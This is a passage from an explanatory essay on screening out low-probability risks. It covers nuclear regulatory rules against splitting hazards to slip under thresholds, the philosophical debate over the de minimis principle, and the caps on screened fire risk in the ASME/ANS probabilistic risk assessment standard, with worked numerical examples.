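The ban on narrow definitions is in the *Yucca Mountain Review Plan* (2003), which the NRC wrote for the staff who would review the application. For each event the department had excluded as too improbable, reviewers had to consider whether it had defined the event "too narrowly". When the department had excluded a scenario class, which is a group of scenarios similar enough to screen together, reviewers also had to examine related classes and judge whether "a narrow definition resulted in the premature exclusion". This method is sensible because parts of a single risk are easiest to recognise when they are compared with each other.

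The plan also required scenario classes to be mutually exclusive and complete. This prevents double counting and gaps, but it does not prevent dividing one hazard into many. For example, pump failure can be split into twelve classes, one for each month, that are mutually exclusive and together cover the year.

The plan did not set a minimum width for a definition, so reviewers had to judge what counted as "too narrowly". For some hazards, the NRC specified the division itself. The department had to estimate separate probabilities for magma that stays underground and magma that erupts. For an accidental nuclear chain reaction in the waste, it could divide events only by location (inside a waste package, near it or farther away), not by fuel type or cause. If chain reactions had a frequency of 0.9 in 100 million per year at each location, all three categories would be below the cutoff, although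 their total would be 2.7 in 100 million. A reviewer who objected would have to argue that the NRC's own categories were too narrow.

Events just above a cutoff are the easiest to screen out by dividing them. Rechard and colleagues report that the first estimate put the chance of a new volcanic cone forming where it could disrupt the repository just above the threshold. If the department had divided that event into two equally likely kinds, each would have fallen below the threshold. The department kept volcanic disruption in its assessments, and its licence application included a scenario class for magma entering the repository.

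### A British test based on safety equipment

The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Design Basis Analysis* (2022) gives British nuclear inspectors a more concrete test. It covers the faults that a plant's designers must show it can withstand under deliberately pessimistic assumptions. If a serious fault is likely to happen more than once in 1,000 years, the regulator expects two different and independent sets of safety measures against it. One set is typical for faults with a frequency between once in 1,000 years and once in 100,000 years, and rarer faults usually fall outside this part of the analysis.

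These boundaries give designers a reason to split one fault into several. A pipe break with a frequency of 2 in 1,000 per year requires two sets of safety measures. If designers divide it into three equally likely kinds of break, each has a frequency of 0.67 in 1,000 per year and requires only one set. The Office for Nuclear Regulation therefore tells inspectors that designers should not subdivide similar faults "to evade requirements". A fault's frequency should normally be the sum for all its causes and milder versions that the same safety measures deal with.

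A designer may divide a fault if its variants need different safety measures. In a pressurised water reactor, for instance, a large pipe break can lower the pressure enough for emergency water to flow in without operator action. After a small break, the pressure may stay high until an operator reduces it with equipment that the large break does not require. Dividing breaks by size is therefore legitimate, but dividing them further into groups that all need the same equipment would not be.

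Inspectors apply similar reasoning when a designer lowers a frequency by adding conditions, for example by counting a fault only when workers are in a particular place. The designer may have a good case if the fault would make no demand on the safety measures without the condition. But if the fault would only be milder and still need the same measures, the lower frequency is suspect. Under the guide, inspectors should also challenge arguments that rely on luck, where the operator cannot check or control the condition.

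This test is more definite than a ban on narrow definitions, but its result depends on how the designer chooses to make the plant safe. In the guide's example, a container might fall while a crane is moving it. If the designer relies on the container surviving the fall, all the ways of dropping it can be grouped together. If the designer relies on preventing falls, operator errors, control faults and mechanical failures may need separate measures, and each may become a separate fault. Suppose each of the three has a frequency of 8 in a million per year. Their combined frequency of 24 in a million is within the range the designer must analyse, but each one alone is just below it. An inspector would then have to decide whether the designer had an engineering reason for treating them separately.

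### Refinement and strategic slicing

Courts face a related problem, because whether someone was negligent can depend on how the court divides up the precautions they failed to take. Fennell, in *Accidents and Aggregates* (2018), gives the example of a cricket ball that leaves an unfenced ground at a height of 7 feet 10 inches and hits a passer-by. An eight-foot fence would have cost $1,000 and prevented $1,200 of harm, so the club seems negligent. But the first six feet would have cost $800 and prevented $1,100 of harm, while the last two would have cost $200 and prevented only $100. The club can admit that it should have built a six-foot fence but argue that such a fence would not have stopped this ball.

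Fennell, a law professor at the University of Chicago, describes a related danger, "strategic slicing," in which people choose their precautions with this kind of argument in mind. Suppose that a towing company pays $100 for a daytime watchman on a barge, which prevents $120 of harm. After an accident at night, the company argues that a second watchman would have cost another $100 and prevented only $85 of harm. That is true, but replacing the daytime watchman with one who lived on board would have cost $80 more and prevented the same additional $85 of harm. Fennell argues that a court should compare what the company did with the alternatives it could have chosen, as well as with possible additions.

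Fennell would let the club rely on the foot-by-foot argument only if it had built the first six feet of the fence. A club that built nothing would have to answer for not building the whole eight-foot fence. Fennell would treat steps as a single precaution when they are so closely related that it would be hard to tell which of them mattered to the accident. An injured person could not combine the missing fence with an unrelated failure, such as bad brakes on the club's car.

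Fennell writes about precautions rather than hazards, but a similar condition would be useful in screening, where analysts could rely on a finer partition only if they had done the finer analysis. In the meteorite example, without any division by size, a cautious analyst would have to assume that every object wider than 3 metres could cause damage up to 1,350 kilometres away. About 1.6 such objects hit the Earth each year, so the estimate would be one damaging strike every 56 years. With 17 size classes and a separate blast radius for each, the estimate falls to about 6.6 damaging strikes per 100 million years. This refinement is legitimate because the total falls as the estimates become more realistic.

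Splitting the 25-to-50-metre class into four classes with the same blast radius adds no information. The total remains 3.1 strikes per 100 million years, and the only change is that all four classes now pass the screening. A reviewer could detect this by asking for the total before and after the split. If the analyst had rerun the impact simulator for each of the four sizes, the total would probably have changed, and the extra classes would have been justified.

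The comparison would not catch every problem, because a real refinement also produces more and smaller parts. The analyst's motive makes no difference to the arithmetic. An engineer who divides meteorites into 17 classes for good reasons and then applies the cutoff to each class discards the same 3.5 strikes per 100 million years as one who does so to hide them. The British guide objects to subdivision meant to evade requirements, whereas the Yucca Mountain plan has safer wording because it covers any definition that is too narrow, whatever the reason.

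## Whether many negligible risks may each be ignored

The de minimis principle holds that a decision-maker may ignore a risk if it is small enough. The name comes from the legal maxim *de minimis non curat lex*, "the law does not concern itself with trifles." Ignoring a risk differs from accepting it, which involves weighing the risk against the benefits. Analysts who screen out scenarios rely on the principle, and philosophers have asked whether it still holds when there are many small risks.

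The threshold for ignoring a risk can apply to the probability of a harm or to its probability multiplied by its severity. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020) object to both versions in *Against the De Minimis Principle*. For harms of equal severity, such as the death of one person, the two versions work the same way.

### From each risk to all of them

The case for ignoring many small risks together has three premises:

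1. Any risk below a certain threshold is negligible.
2. A decision-maker may ignore a negligible risk.
3. Anyone who may ignore each of several risks may ignore all of them together.

If these are true, a decision-maker may ignore any number of risks, as long as each is below the threshold. But many small risks can add up to a large one, and hardly anyone who accepts the principle thinks a decision-maker may ignore a large risk.

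The lottery paradox, which the philosopher Henry Kyburg published in 1961, shows what is wrong with concluding that many risks can be ignored together because each can be ignored alone. A lottery has a million tickets, and exactly one will win. Each ticket has a 1 in a million chance, so it seems reasonable to believe of any particular ticket that it will lose. If it is also reasonable to combine reasonable beliefs, then it is reasonable to believe that every ticket will lose, even though one is certain to win.

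The paradox becomes a problem about risk if someone must draw one ticket from a barrel of a million, and each ticket causes death in a different way. Each way of dying has a 1 in a million chance, which is negligible if the threshold is 1 in 100,000. Ignoring all of them would mean treating a certain death as if it could not happen.

By Boole's inequality, the chance of at least one harm is no larger than the sum of the separate probabilities. If that sum is 1 in 1,000, a person who ignores every risk will almost certainly come to no harm, but once it reaches 1, the inequality no longer limits the chance of harm. Ignoring all the risks together is therefore safe if the sum is small, but a threshold on each probability does not keep the sum small.

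A defender of the principle could give up that step and say that a person may ignore any one of the tickets but not all of them. This is consistent, but it requires a further rule about how many tickets a person may ignore, because the hundred-thousandth ticket is no more dangerous than the first.

### Why regulators use cutoffs

The practical argument for the principle is that regulators have limited time and money but face a nearly endless number of small risks. Whipple (1987), in *De Minimis Risk*, points out that nobody has seriously proposed banning every food additive that contains a radioactive molecule or two, since that would ban virtually everything. Better instruments had by then made the problem worse by letting chemists detect some substances at parts per trillion, so regulators had to decide about exposures that nobody would have noticed ten years earlier.

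In a 1979 editorial reprinted in Whipple's book, the environmental scientist Cyril Comar proposed that society ignore, for the time being, any risk of death below about 1 in 100,000 per year, unless the risk has no benefit or is easy to avoid. He proposed eliminating risks above about 1 in 10,000 per year, unless they have overriding benefits, and studying those in between. In his example, a young American child in 1975 had a 1 in 1,425 chance of dying that year from all causes. An additional risk of 1 in 100,000 would raise this to 1.014 in 1,425.

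Cutoffs of this kind are common in American regulation. Adler (2007), in *Why De Minimis?*, counts as a cutoff any rule that makes a decision depend partly on whether an outcome's probability is above or below a low threshold. Under one such rule, the EPA does not require the clean-up of an old waste site if the site adds less than 1 in a million to the lifetime cancer risk of a person with the highest reasonable exposure. Building codes typically aim to prevent collapse in all but extreme earthquakes, often defined as those expected less than once in 475 years. Some thresholds are higher. Engineers have designed many levees for the "100-year flood", which has a 1 per cent chance of being exceeded in any year and therefore about 26 per cent over 30 years.

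Adler, a law professor, argues that perfectly rational decision-makers would have no use for such cutoffs. On the standard account, they would judge a policy by its expected value. For any possible outcome O, this is

P(O) × (value if O happens) + (1 − P(O)) × (value if O does not happen).

An outcome counts for less as its probability falls, but its weight never suddenly drops to zero. Ignoring risks below a cutoff can therefore only leave the decision unchanged or make it worse. Moral theories based on rights do not clearly support cutoffs either. In one of Adler's examples, a man plays Russian roulette with someone else's life for thrills, using a bomb that has a 1 in 10 million chance of exploding. If it explodes, he seems to have wronged his victim, however small the chance was.

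Officials cannot consider every possible outcome, so a cutoff may be justified because it saves effort. Adler accepts this as a potential defence but finds no method for telling good cutoffs from bad ones. To learn whether skipping the full analysis is worthwhile, an official would need to know what it would recommend, and finding out takes the effort the cutoff was meant to save.

Adler also warns that a cutoff can distort a decision if the ignored outcomes have a substantial combined probability and tend to be better or worse than the others. Suppose that a project brings a benefit of $1 million but can fail in 200 mutually exclusive ways, each with a probability of 1 in 2,000 and a cost of $20 million. The chance of failure is 10 per cent and the expected loss is $2 million, which exceeds the benefit. An official who ignores every outcome with a probability below 1 in 1,000 would count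 none of these losses and approve the project. Ignoring outcomes would make little difference if they were good and bad in the same proportions as the rest, but every accident scenario is harmful, so each omission lowers the estimated risk.

### When exemptions accumulate

Mumpower (1986), in *An Analysis of the de minimis Strategy for Risk Management*, thinks that ignoring small risks is beneficial or harmless in most cases. But the level of risk a regulator actually ignores can sometimes be very different from the nominal level. Mumpower therefore recommends judging the strategy by the whole portfolio of risks that would build up over time, even if each exemption looks reasonable by itself.

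If the child in Comar's example faced 50 additional risks of 1 in 100,000 per year, the nominal level would still be 1 in 100,000, but the actual additional risk would be 1 in 2,000. The child's chance of dying that year would rise from 1 in 1,425 to about 1 in 830. Ten such exemptions would be enough to reach 1 in 10,000, the level at which Comar wanted society to eliminate a risk that lacked overriding benefits.

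The National Academies' *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management* distinguishes two ways exposures can accumulate. A person may take in the same pesticide from water, air and several foods, but one or two sources usually dominate, so the total is unlikely to be more than several times the largest. The number of different substances is a bigger worry. If drinking water contained 300 chemicals, each with a cancer risk of 1 in 10 million per year, the combined risk would be 3 in 100,000 per year. Regulators can allow for this by setting a lower threshold where there are more sources, but only if they have some idea of how many sources there are. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, uses stricter levels for food additives than others have proposed for radiation, which has far fewer sources.

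A fixed limit on individual risk also allows far more deaths in a large population than in a small one. Joshua Menkes and R. Scott Frey, in a chapter of Whipple's book, consider a hazard that kills one person every thousand years on average. In a town of 1,000 people, each person's risk is 1 in a million per year. If the same expected harm is spread over 250 million people, each person's risk is only about 4 in a trillion per year.

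Menkes and Frey also point out that each government agency has its own jurisdiction and tends to treat other risks as someone else's problem. Several agencies may then each accept small risks without any of them calculating the total risk to a member of the public.

### A nearly certain death that nobody considers

Lundgren and Stefánsson turn the problem of accumulation into a dilemma, beginning with the level of the threshold. The philosopher Martin Peterson had suggested that nobody doubts a lifetime risk of 1 in a trillion is negligible. But if each person in a world of 10^20 people faced that risk of death, about 100 million would be expected to die. A risk of 1 in 10,000, on the other hand, might look negligible to a community of 100, where the expected number of deaths is 0.01. They conclude that the threshold must depend on the context, including how many people bear the risk.

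But the same risk can then be negligible for one decision-maker and not for another. Suppose that a new chemical gives each of 5 million people a 1 in a million chance of dying, and that they live in 5,000 towns of 1,000 people each. Each town has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing anyone. If a town council may ignore a risk that small, all 5,000 councils may approve the chemical without considering deaths at all. Across the country, the expected number of deaths is five, and if the deaths are independent, the chance of at least one is about 99.3 per cent. Every council has followed the principle correctly, but together they have ignored the nearly certain death of at least one person.

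Lundgren and Stefánsson argue against the obvious remedy, which is to make the decision for the country as a whole. By the same reasoning, a regulator would also have to consider future generations and the other chemicals that people can be expected to introduce. No ordinary person or agency can make such an assessment, and even a perfectly rational one might fail because it could not predict the future. The principle would also no longer save any effort. And if decision-makers may choose freely between the local and the global view, the principle yields contradictory recommendations.

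The objection to the local view is hard to answer because it relies on little more than addition. The objection to the global view is weaker because it assumes that the regulator must work out the largest possible total. A national regulator could add up the deaths from one chemical without forecasting the whole future of the chemical industry. That total would be incomplete, but it would reveal the five expected deaths. It would still be difficult to explain why the regulator should stop at one chemical or one country.

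Aven and Seif (2022), in *On the Foundation and Use of the De Minimis Principle*, defend the principle as a "meaningful and useful perspective for handling risk in practice". They note that the debate has relied largely on probabilities, and also consider views of risk that emphasise uncertainty. Uncertainty matters because equal probabilities can rest on different amounts of knowledge. A gambler may give heads a probability of one half because the coin is known to be fair, or because both sides are known to be the same but nobody knows whether they are heads or tails. A knowledge threshold might therefore allow people to ignore a risk only when they have strong evidence that it is small.

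In their rejoinder, *Can a Knowledge Threshold Save the De Minimis Principle?*, Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022) clarify their argument that problems arise whether the principle is applied locally or globally. They had already argued in 2020 that these problems recur at every level of confidence for which a threshold is set. The chemical example supports them, because the councils' decisions would still lead to about five deaths even if scientists knew the 1 in a million figure exactly. Requiring good evidence would help with a different problem, raised by Ord and colleagues, that the estimates themselves may be wrong.

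Lundgren and Stefánsson have another objection, which does not depend on adding up risks. A committee is choosing between two playground paints, which are identical except that one contains a chemical that can cause cancer in children with a very rare condition. If the committee ignores this risk completely, it must treat the paints as equally good. But the safer paint is better if such a child comes to the playground and no worse if none does. Decision theorists say it statewise dominates the other paint, and most think a rational person never chooses a dominated option.

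### Abnormality instead of probability

The philosopher Martin Smith keeps the principle but measures small risks differently. *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* argues that a person may ignore an outcome if it would be sufficiently abnormal. An outcome is abnormal if, given the evidence, it would need a special explanation. A 20-minute bus ride that takes an hour needs one, such as a breakdown or a road closure, but an unusually good hand of cards needs no explanation beyond luck. Smith calls risk measured in this way "normic".

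The theory gives every outcome a degree of abnormality, written ab, which starts at 0 for the most normal outcomes. A person may ignore any outcome above a chosen degree and then weigh the others by their probabilities as usual. The theory also allows a person to include every outcome.

Abnormality and probability differ in how they treat the statement "A or B happens". If A and B cannot both happen, the probability of the statement is the sum of their probabilities. Its abnormality is the smaller of their two degrees:

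ab(A or B) = min(ab(A), ab(B)).

Explaining why A happened, or why B happened, is enough to explain why at least one of them happened, so "A or B" is only as abnormal as the less abnormal of the two. Suppose that the threshold for ignoring a risk is a degree of abnormality of 3, and that a thousand possible equipment failures each have a degree of 4 or more. The statement that at least one of them happens also has a degree of at least 4, so a person who may ignore each failure may ignore them all. An analyst can't get around the threshold by splitting an outcome into parts, because if the outcome is too normal to ignore, at least one of its parts is equally normal.

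The theory also avoids the lottery paradox. Some ticket must win, so the statement that one wins has degree 0. That degree is the smallest of the individual tickets' degrees, and all the tickets are equally normal, so each has degree 0. Nobody may therefore ignore any ticket, however many there are.

Under the theory, a person who may ignore each risk may also ignore all of them together, but the theory puts no limit on their total probability. Smith himself gives the example of a damaged building whose roof rests on 20 supports and collapses if any one of them fails. Engineers have tested every support, so any failure would be abnormal. If each has an independent 1 per cent chance of failing, the roof has an 18 per cent chance of collapsing. Yet a collapse is only as abnormal as the least abnormal failure, so the theory may allow the residents to ignore it. A stricter threshold would prevent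 this, but Smith admits that choosing one just to handle this case would look ad hoc, and he leaves the problem open. A reactor with many well-tested components raises the same difficulty.

Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023), in *Can the Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory Save the De Minimis Principle?*, make three arguments against the theory, beginning with the playground paint. If the child's condition is abnormal enough, the theory treats the two paints as equally good. Smith suggests breaking ties by ordinary expected value, with every outcome included, so the committee would have to choose the safer paint. This removes the violation of dominance, but it works only for exact ties. If the safer paint cost a cent more per tin, the cheaper one would be better on the outcomes the committee had to consider, and the theory would permit buying it.

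Lundgren and Stefánsson also object that people could ignore dangers that are cheap to deal with. Hypothyroidism, an underactive thyroid gland, is a departure from normal bodily function, but it can be fatal if untreated and the treatment is inexpensive. Smith replies that abnormality depends on the evidence. Once a patient has symptoms, the absence of disease may need as much explaining as the disease would. Smith thinks a person with no symptoms and no known tick bite can reasonably ignore Lyme disease when booking a holiday.

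The reply works well for one traveller but less well for a health service responsible for a million similar people, some of whom almost certainly have the disease. If it would be normal for at least one of them to have it, the rule for "or" implies that it would be normal for each of them, so the traveller may not ignore it. If it would be abnormal for each of them, the health service may ignore the disease even though someone almost certainly has it. Replacing probability with abnormality therefore does not remove the conflict between the towns and the country.

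The remaining objection is that the most severe outcomes may also be the most abnormal. Lundgren and Stefánsson give the example of radon, a radioactive gas that some building materials release, usually in small amounts. Very high levels are unusual and especially dangerous. Smith answers that knowing the average level does not make a high level abnormal. A high level would need a special explanation only if, for example, the material had already passed a thorough test.

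Smith accepts that the theory sometimes lets people ignore extremely severe outcomes, and thinks it should. For example, a shopper may be choosing between two grocery shops, and the route to one passes some diplomatic buildings. That route carries a slightly higher chance of hitting an envoy's car, disrupting urgent negotiations and indirectly starting a nuclear war. Nuclear war is so bad that even this tiny probability could outweigh the distance and the prices in an expected-value calculation, but Smith thinks a rational shopper may ignore that risk.

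Analysts often screen out a natural hazard because records show that it is rare. But if statistics alone do not make an event abnormal, as the answer about radon suggests, the rarity of meteorite strikes would not by itself justify ignoring them. Oddly, analysts could still ignore any number of failures of tested equipment. Smith's theory would therefore change which scenarios analysts may leave out, but it would not limit their combined risk.

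### Objections to a cap on the screened total

A cap on the screened total, which some nuclear rules include, lets analysts ignore small risks only while their sum stays within a fixed limit. With a cap of 1 in 1,000, the person facing a barrel of a million fatal tickets could ignore up to 1,000 of them but would have to consider the rest. Splitting a risk into smaller ones doesn't get around the cap, because the sum stays the same. The cap also resolves the roof example, because a single support's 1 per cent chance of failing already exceeds it.

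The conflict between local and global decisions also affects a cap, because someone must choose what it covers. Suppose the scenarios screened out for each reactor may total up to one core-damaging accident per million years. In a fleet of 400 reactors operating for 60 years, the ignored scenarios could add up to 0.024 expected accidents, or about a 2.4 per cent chance of at least one. With ten times as many reactors, the expected number would be 0.24. A regulator concerned about the whole fleet would need a lower cap for each reactor. Adjusting the cap is easier than adjusting a cutoff for each scenario, because anyone can count the reactors, whereas the number of scenarios depends on how the analyst divides the hazards.

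A cap requires more information than a cutoff, but much less than Lundgren and Stefánsson's global assessment. Analysts need an estimate, or at least an upper bound, for every scenario they drop, but they do not have to predict every future risk to the population.

The playground paint problem remains if analysts leave the capped risks out of their results. Two reactors that differ only in that one has a few extra screened-out scenarios would have the same reported risk. Analysts could avoid this by adding a rough estimate of the total screened-out risk to each reactor's reported risk. They would still save most of the work of modelling each scenario, and the safer reactor would have the lower figure. If they report only an upper bound, they need to calculate it separately for each reactor, because using the full cap for both would hide the difference again.

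Capping the frequency of accidents does not necessarily limit the harm. If the total frequency is 1 in a million per year, the expected toll is one death in a million years when each accident kills one person, but one death every ten years when each kills 100,000. Where severity varies this much, the limit should apply to expected harm, although this brings back the shopper's difficulty with tiny probabilities of enormous disasters.

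A cap also does not show whether a risk would be cheap to remove. Lundgren and Stefánsson, citing Mumpower, point out that a safety measure can be worth its cost even when the risk is negligible. A plant might be well within its cap and still have a scenario that a $50 valve would eliminate. Comar's rule did not exempt risks that were easy to avoid, whatever their size. A cap could include the same exception, but analysts would then have to look for simple remedies before dropping a scenario.

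Adler's objection that nobody has a method for deciding which cutoffs are justified also applies to the choice of a cap on total ignored risk. There may be no good reason to set the cap at 1 in a million per year rather than 2 in a million. But a regulator who chooses the higher figure knows that the listed scenarios can add at most another 1 in a million to the ignored risk. Doubling a cutoff for individual scenarios could increase the ignored risk by an unknown amount, because any number of scenarios may fall between the old cutoff and the new one.

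## Nuclear rules that limit or keep the screened total

American nuclear engineers already cap the screened total, most clearly in the rules for fires inside a plant. A fire in one room can disable the pumps and switches there, and also equipment elsewhere whose cables pass through that room. Analysts therefore have to consider every room, but a plant has too many to study each in detail.

The cap comes from a PRA standard that the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) and the American Nuclear Society (ANS) publish jointly. The NRC endorses the 2009 edition, with corrections, in Regulatory Guide 1.200, its 2020 guide on the acceptability of PRA results. Operators do not have to follow the guide and may justify another method. If they do follow it, qualified peer reviewers check the PRA against the standard, and NRC staff can then skip an in-depth review. As a result, peer reviewers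 rather than NRC staff usually check whether a plant has kept within the cap.

### How analysts screen fire compartments

Analysts first divide the plant into compartments. Each boundary must be able to substantially confine fire damage, as a thick wall can. This gives analysts less freedom than they have with meteorites or floods, because drawing a line across a floor does not create two compartments. They then list the equipment that matters for safety, trace its cables, and record which compartments each cable passes through.

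The next step is a rough CDF for each compartment. In Jung, Jin and Kang (2025), in *A Semi-Detailed Method for Fire Scenario Analysis in Fire PSA*, the contribution of one fire scenario is the product of three numbers:

ignition frequency × probability that the fire damages its targets × CCDP.

The middle factor takes the most work to estimate. Analysts need to know how hot the fire gets, how far away the nearest cable is, and how soon sprinklers or staff put the fire out. Many assessments avoid this work by assuming that any fire destroys everything in the room, which sets the factor to 1.

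One of the examples is a fire in an electrical cabinet, which starts with a frequency of 3.57 in 100,000 per year. If the fire destroys everything in the room, the probability of core damage is 3 in 1,000. The rough estimate is therefore

0.0000357 × 0.003 ≈ 0.000000107 per year,

or about 1 in 10 million. The true contribution is probably much smaller, since more detailed calculations for the same cabinet gave results at least eight times lower.

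Analysts study a compartment in detail if its rough estimate is above a cutoff, and they may keep the rough estimates for the others. They also need a cutoff for the large early release frequency (LERF), the expected number of accidents per year that release a large amount of radioactive material before emergency measures, such as evacuation, can protect the people nearby.

### The cap in the 2009 edition

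A cutoff for each compartment does not limit the total for all of them. The 2009 edition of the standard addresses this in requirement QNS-C1, whose strictness depends on the "capability category" of the assessment. Of the three categories, the higher ones demand more detail and realism. According to *A Review of ASME/ANS PRA Standard 2022* (Jung, Jin and Kang, 2024), Category II is generally acceptable for most uses of a PRA, while Category I may be enough for some.

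The combined CDF of all the screened-out compartments must be less than 10 per cent of the plant's total fire CDF for Category II, and less than 1 per cent for Category III. The same percentages apply separately to LERF.

Suppose that a plant uses a cutoff of 1 in 10 million per year and that 40 compartments fall below it, with rough estimates that add up to 1.2 in a million. The compartments above the cutoff contribute 8.8 in a million, so the plant's fire CDF is 10 in a million. The 40 compartments together make up 12 per cent of that total, which exceeds the Category II cap even though each one is below the cutoff.

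The analysts can solve this by studying a few more compartments in detail. Suppose the four largest of the 40 have rough estimates of 9 in 100 million each, and a detailed study lowers each to 1 in 100 million. The other 36 compartments add up to 8.4 in 10 million, or 8.7 per cent of a fire CDF that is now about 9.7 in a million. The plant now meets the cap after four extra studies rather than 40.

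Category III would be far stricter. The screened total would have to be less than about 1 in 10 million, the same as the cutoff for a single compartment, so the analysts could leave out only a handful of typical compartments.

A separate cap on LERF is useful because compartments that contribute little to CDF can contribute a large share of LERF. Suppose a plant has a fire CDF of 10 in a million and a fire LERF of 2 in 10 million. The screened-out compartments contribute 5 in 10 million to CDF, or 5 per cent, which is within the Category II cap. But if one in ten of those accidents leads to a large early release, the compartments also contribute 5 in 100 million to LERF. That is 25 per cent of the plant's fire LERF, so the analysts would have to study some of the compartments in detail.

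### Why the base of the percentage matters

The 2009 edition of the standard capped the risk from screened compartments at 10 per cent of the risk from internal events, meaning equipment failures and operator errors that start inside the plant. The NRC objected that the criteria should relate to the fire risk and changed the wording accordingly. In the 2020 guide, the NRC repeats this correction from its 2009 position on the standard, which it carried over with no changes except to some definitions.

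If a plant has an internal-events CDF of 20 in a million and a fire CDF of 4 in a million, the original wording allows its screened-out compartments to contribute up to 2 in a million, half of the fire CDF. With a cutoff of 1 in 10 million per compartment, 20 compartments just below the cutoff could be screened out. The corrected wording lowers the limit to 4 in 10 million, enough for only four such compartments.

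The correction can loosen the cap. Fiely and colleagues give the AP1000 a CDF of 4 in 10 million from internal events and 7 in 10 million from fire. The original wording would have capped the screened total at 4 in 100 million, and the corrected wording caps it at 7 in 100 million. Both limits are lower than the illustrative cutoff of 1 in 10 million, so a single compartment just below that cutoff could exceed the cap. The cap therefore limits the screened total for a very safe design even when analysts use a cutoff meant for older plants.

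The NRC also found that the fire requirements used the word "significant" without specifying whether it meant significant for the total CDF, the internal-events CDF or the fire CDF. It chose the fire CDF here too. A compartment's contribution of 3 in 10 million would equal 1.5 per cent of the internal-events CDF in the first plant above, but 7.5 per cent of its fire CDF.

Even with the right base, a percentage cap does not limit the absolute risk. A plant with a fire CDF of 50 in a million can leave 5 in a million in its screened-out compartments and still meet the cap, while a plant with a tenth of that CDF can leave only 0.5 in a million. Overestimating the base also raises the cap, just as it raises a cutoff set as a share of the plant's risk. If a crude estimate for one large cable room is 20 in a million too high, the Category II limit rises by 2 in a million.

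### Adding the rough estimates back

The second safeguard in the fire rules is that the rough estimates stay in the total. Under the NRC's guide, analysts add the CDF and LERF of every compartment they screened out quantitatively to the results for the compartments they studied in detail. In the invented plant, the reported fire CDF is therefore 9.7 in a million. Without the 36 remaining compartments, it would have been 8.8 in a million.

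Even when the estimates are added back, the cap is needed to limit how much of the total rests on rough estimates. Without it, analysts could leave most of the plant with rough estimates. The total would then be complete but probably far too high, and it would not show reliably which rooms were the most dangerous. If analysts applied the cap but did not add the estimates back, the reported fire CDF could be up to a tenth too low.

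Adding the estimates back also avoids the difficulty with the two playground paints, because a plant with an extra screened-out compartment reports a slightly higher risk than an otherwise identical plant without it.

Analysts must also consider the compartments again when they study fires that spread between rooms. A storeroom may contain nothing important, and a fire confined to it would do little harm. But if the fire can pass through a failed door into a room full of control cables, the storeroom matters because the accident could start there. Separate estimates for each compartment would miss this, even when added together.

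### Compartments that never receive an estimate

Analysts may also use general criteria to drop compartments before making any numerical estimate. This qualitative screening is optional. For example, an analyst might drop an office that contains no safety equipment or cables and where a fire would not force the reactor to shut down. The NRC's guide describes these compartments as negligible contributors that are "considered no further".

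Analysts have no rough estimate of the risk from these compartments, so they can't add it back or count it towards the cap. Suppose analysts drop 60 rooms on qualitative grounds, and each room's true contribution is 5 in a billion per year, for a total of 3 in 10 million per year. Including them would raise the invented plant's screened share from 8.7 to about 11 per cent, above the Category II limit, but the published figures would still show 8.7 per cent.

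Qualitative screening is safe if the rooms really cannot contribute to an accident. A room with no relevant equipment or cables contributes almost exactly zero risk, and 60 such rooms together still contribute almost zero. The danger is a mistake in the records. If the cable drawings omit a cable that runs through one of the offices, the analysts will wrongly drop that office, and they won't be able to see the mistake in the assessment's numbers. Walking through the plant can catch some of these errors.

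The guide does ask for scenarios involving "all screened" compartments in the analysis of spreading fires, which may return some of these rooms to the analysis. Analysts could also count the rooms in the total by giving each a deliberately high estimate, even a very crude one. For 60 rooms at no more than 1 in a billion each, the total would be at most 6 in 100 million, and a reviewer could see at once that it hardly mattered. If nobody can justify so low a figure for a room, it probably should not have been screened out on qualitative grounds.

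Fire is unusual in having both safeguards. For floods that start inside the plant, such as from a burst cooling pipe, the NRC's guide says that the criteria for dropping scenarios should be "well-defined and justified". Its summary of an acceptable flood analysis includes no step for adding the dropped scenarios back. Weather and other external hazards have their own rules, which mostly test one hazard at a time.

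### A general cap in the 2022 edition

ASME and ANS changed the cap when they issued a new edition of the standard in 2022. They removed the separate set of requirements for screening fire compartments by number and moved its contents to the part on calculating fire risk. That part now refers to a general criterion, SCR-2, which other parts of the standard also use. Jung and colleagues reproduce it. An analyst may screen out an item in either of two ways:

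- The item contributes less than 1 per cent of the total for all the items subject to screening.
- The item contributes less than 1 in 100 million per reactor-year to CDF and less than 1 in a billion to LERF.

In both cases, the items screened out must add up to no more than 5 per cent of the group being screened. The requirement that refers to SCR-2 defines that group, which could be the plant's compartments in a fire analysis.

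| Edition | Cap on the screened total | Base of the percentage |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, Category II | 10% | Total fire CDF and LERF, as corrected by the NRC |
| 2009, Category III | 1% | Total fire CDF and LERF, as corrected by the NRC |
| 2022 | 5% | The group of items subject to screening |

For most assessments, the new cap is half the old one. The invented plant, with 8.7 per cent of its fire risk in screened-out compartments, would meet the 2009 cap for Category II but not the 2022 cap. The new edition has no Category III, so the cap is now five times as high for an operator who had aimed for that category. ASME/ANS's *Standard for Level 1/Large Early Release Frequency Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2024) explains that Category II already calls for refined and realistic analysis of the elements that matter most, and that a standard meant to set minimum requirements need not go further.

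The 5 per cent cap prevents analysts from getting around the 1 per cent test by dividing a plant's whole fire risk into 101 equal scenarios. They could drop only five of these, which add up to 4.95 per cent. However finely they divided the risk, they could not drop more than 5 per cent of it.

The 5 per cent cap also holds when analysts apply it separately to any number of groups, provided that the groups do not overlap. Suppose a plant's risk of 10 in a million consists of three groups with 8, 1.5 and 0.5 in a million. Five per cent of each is 0.4, 0.075 and 0.025 in a million, which adds up to 0.5 in a million, or 5 per cent of the whole. With a fixed cap of 1 in 10 million for each group, however, dividing one group into three would triple the risk that analysts could leave out from that group.

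The choice of groups can still affect the quality of the results. If the analyst merges the largest and smallest groups in this example, the combined group has a risk of 8.5 in a million and a cap of 0.425 in a million. The analyst could use the entire cap on the smallest group and drop 85 per cent of its risk. The total omitted would still be within 5 per cent, but the assessment would contain little information about one type of accident. An engineer who wanted to know how to prevent that type would need a separate cap for it.

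Which of the two single-item tests is looser depends on the group's total CDF. When the total is 10 in a million, the 1 per cent test allows an item of up to 1 in 10 million, ten times the fixed cutoff. When the total is below 1 in a million, the fixed cutoff is looser. For the AP1000's fire risk of 7 in 10 million, an item could contribute almost 1 in 100 million and pass, but the cap on the screened total would be 3.5 in 100 million, which would allow only three such items.

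ASME/ANS describe the changes in the 2024 edition as minimal and editorial, apart from two expanded requirements on human reliability (the study of operator mistakes). So the cap should be the same in both editions.

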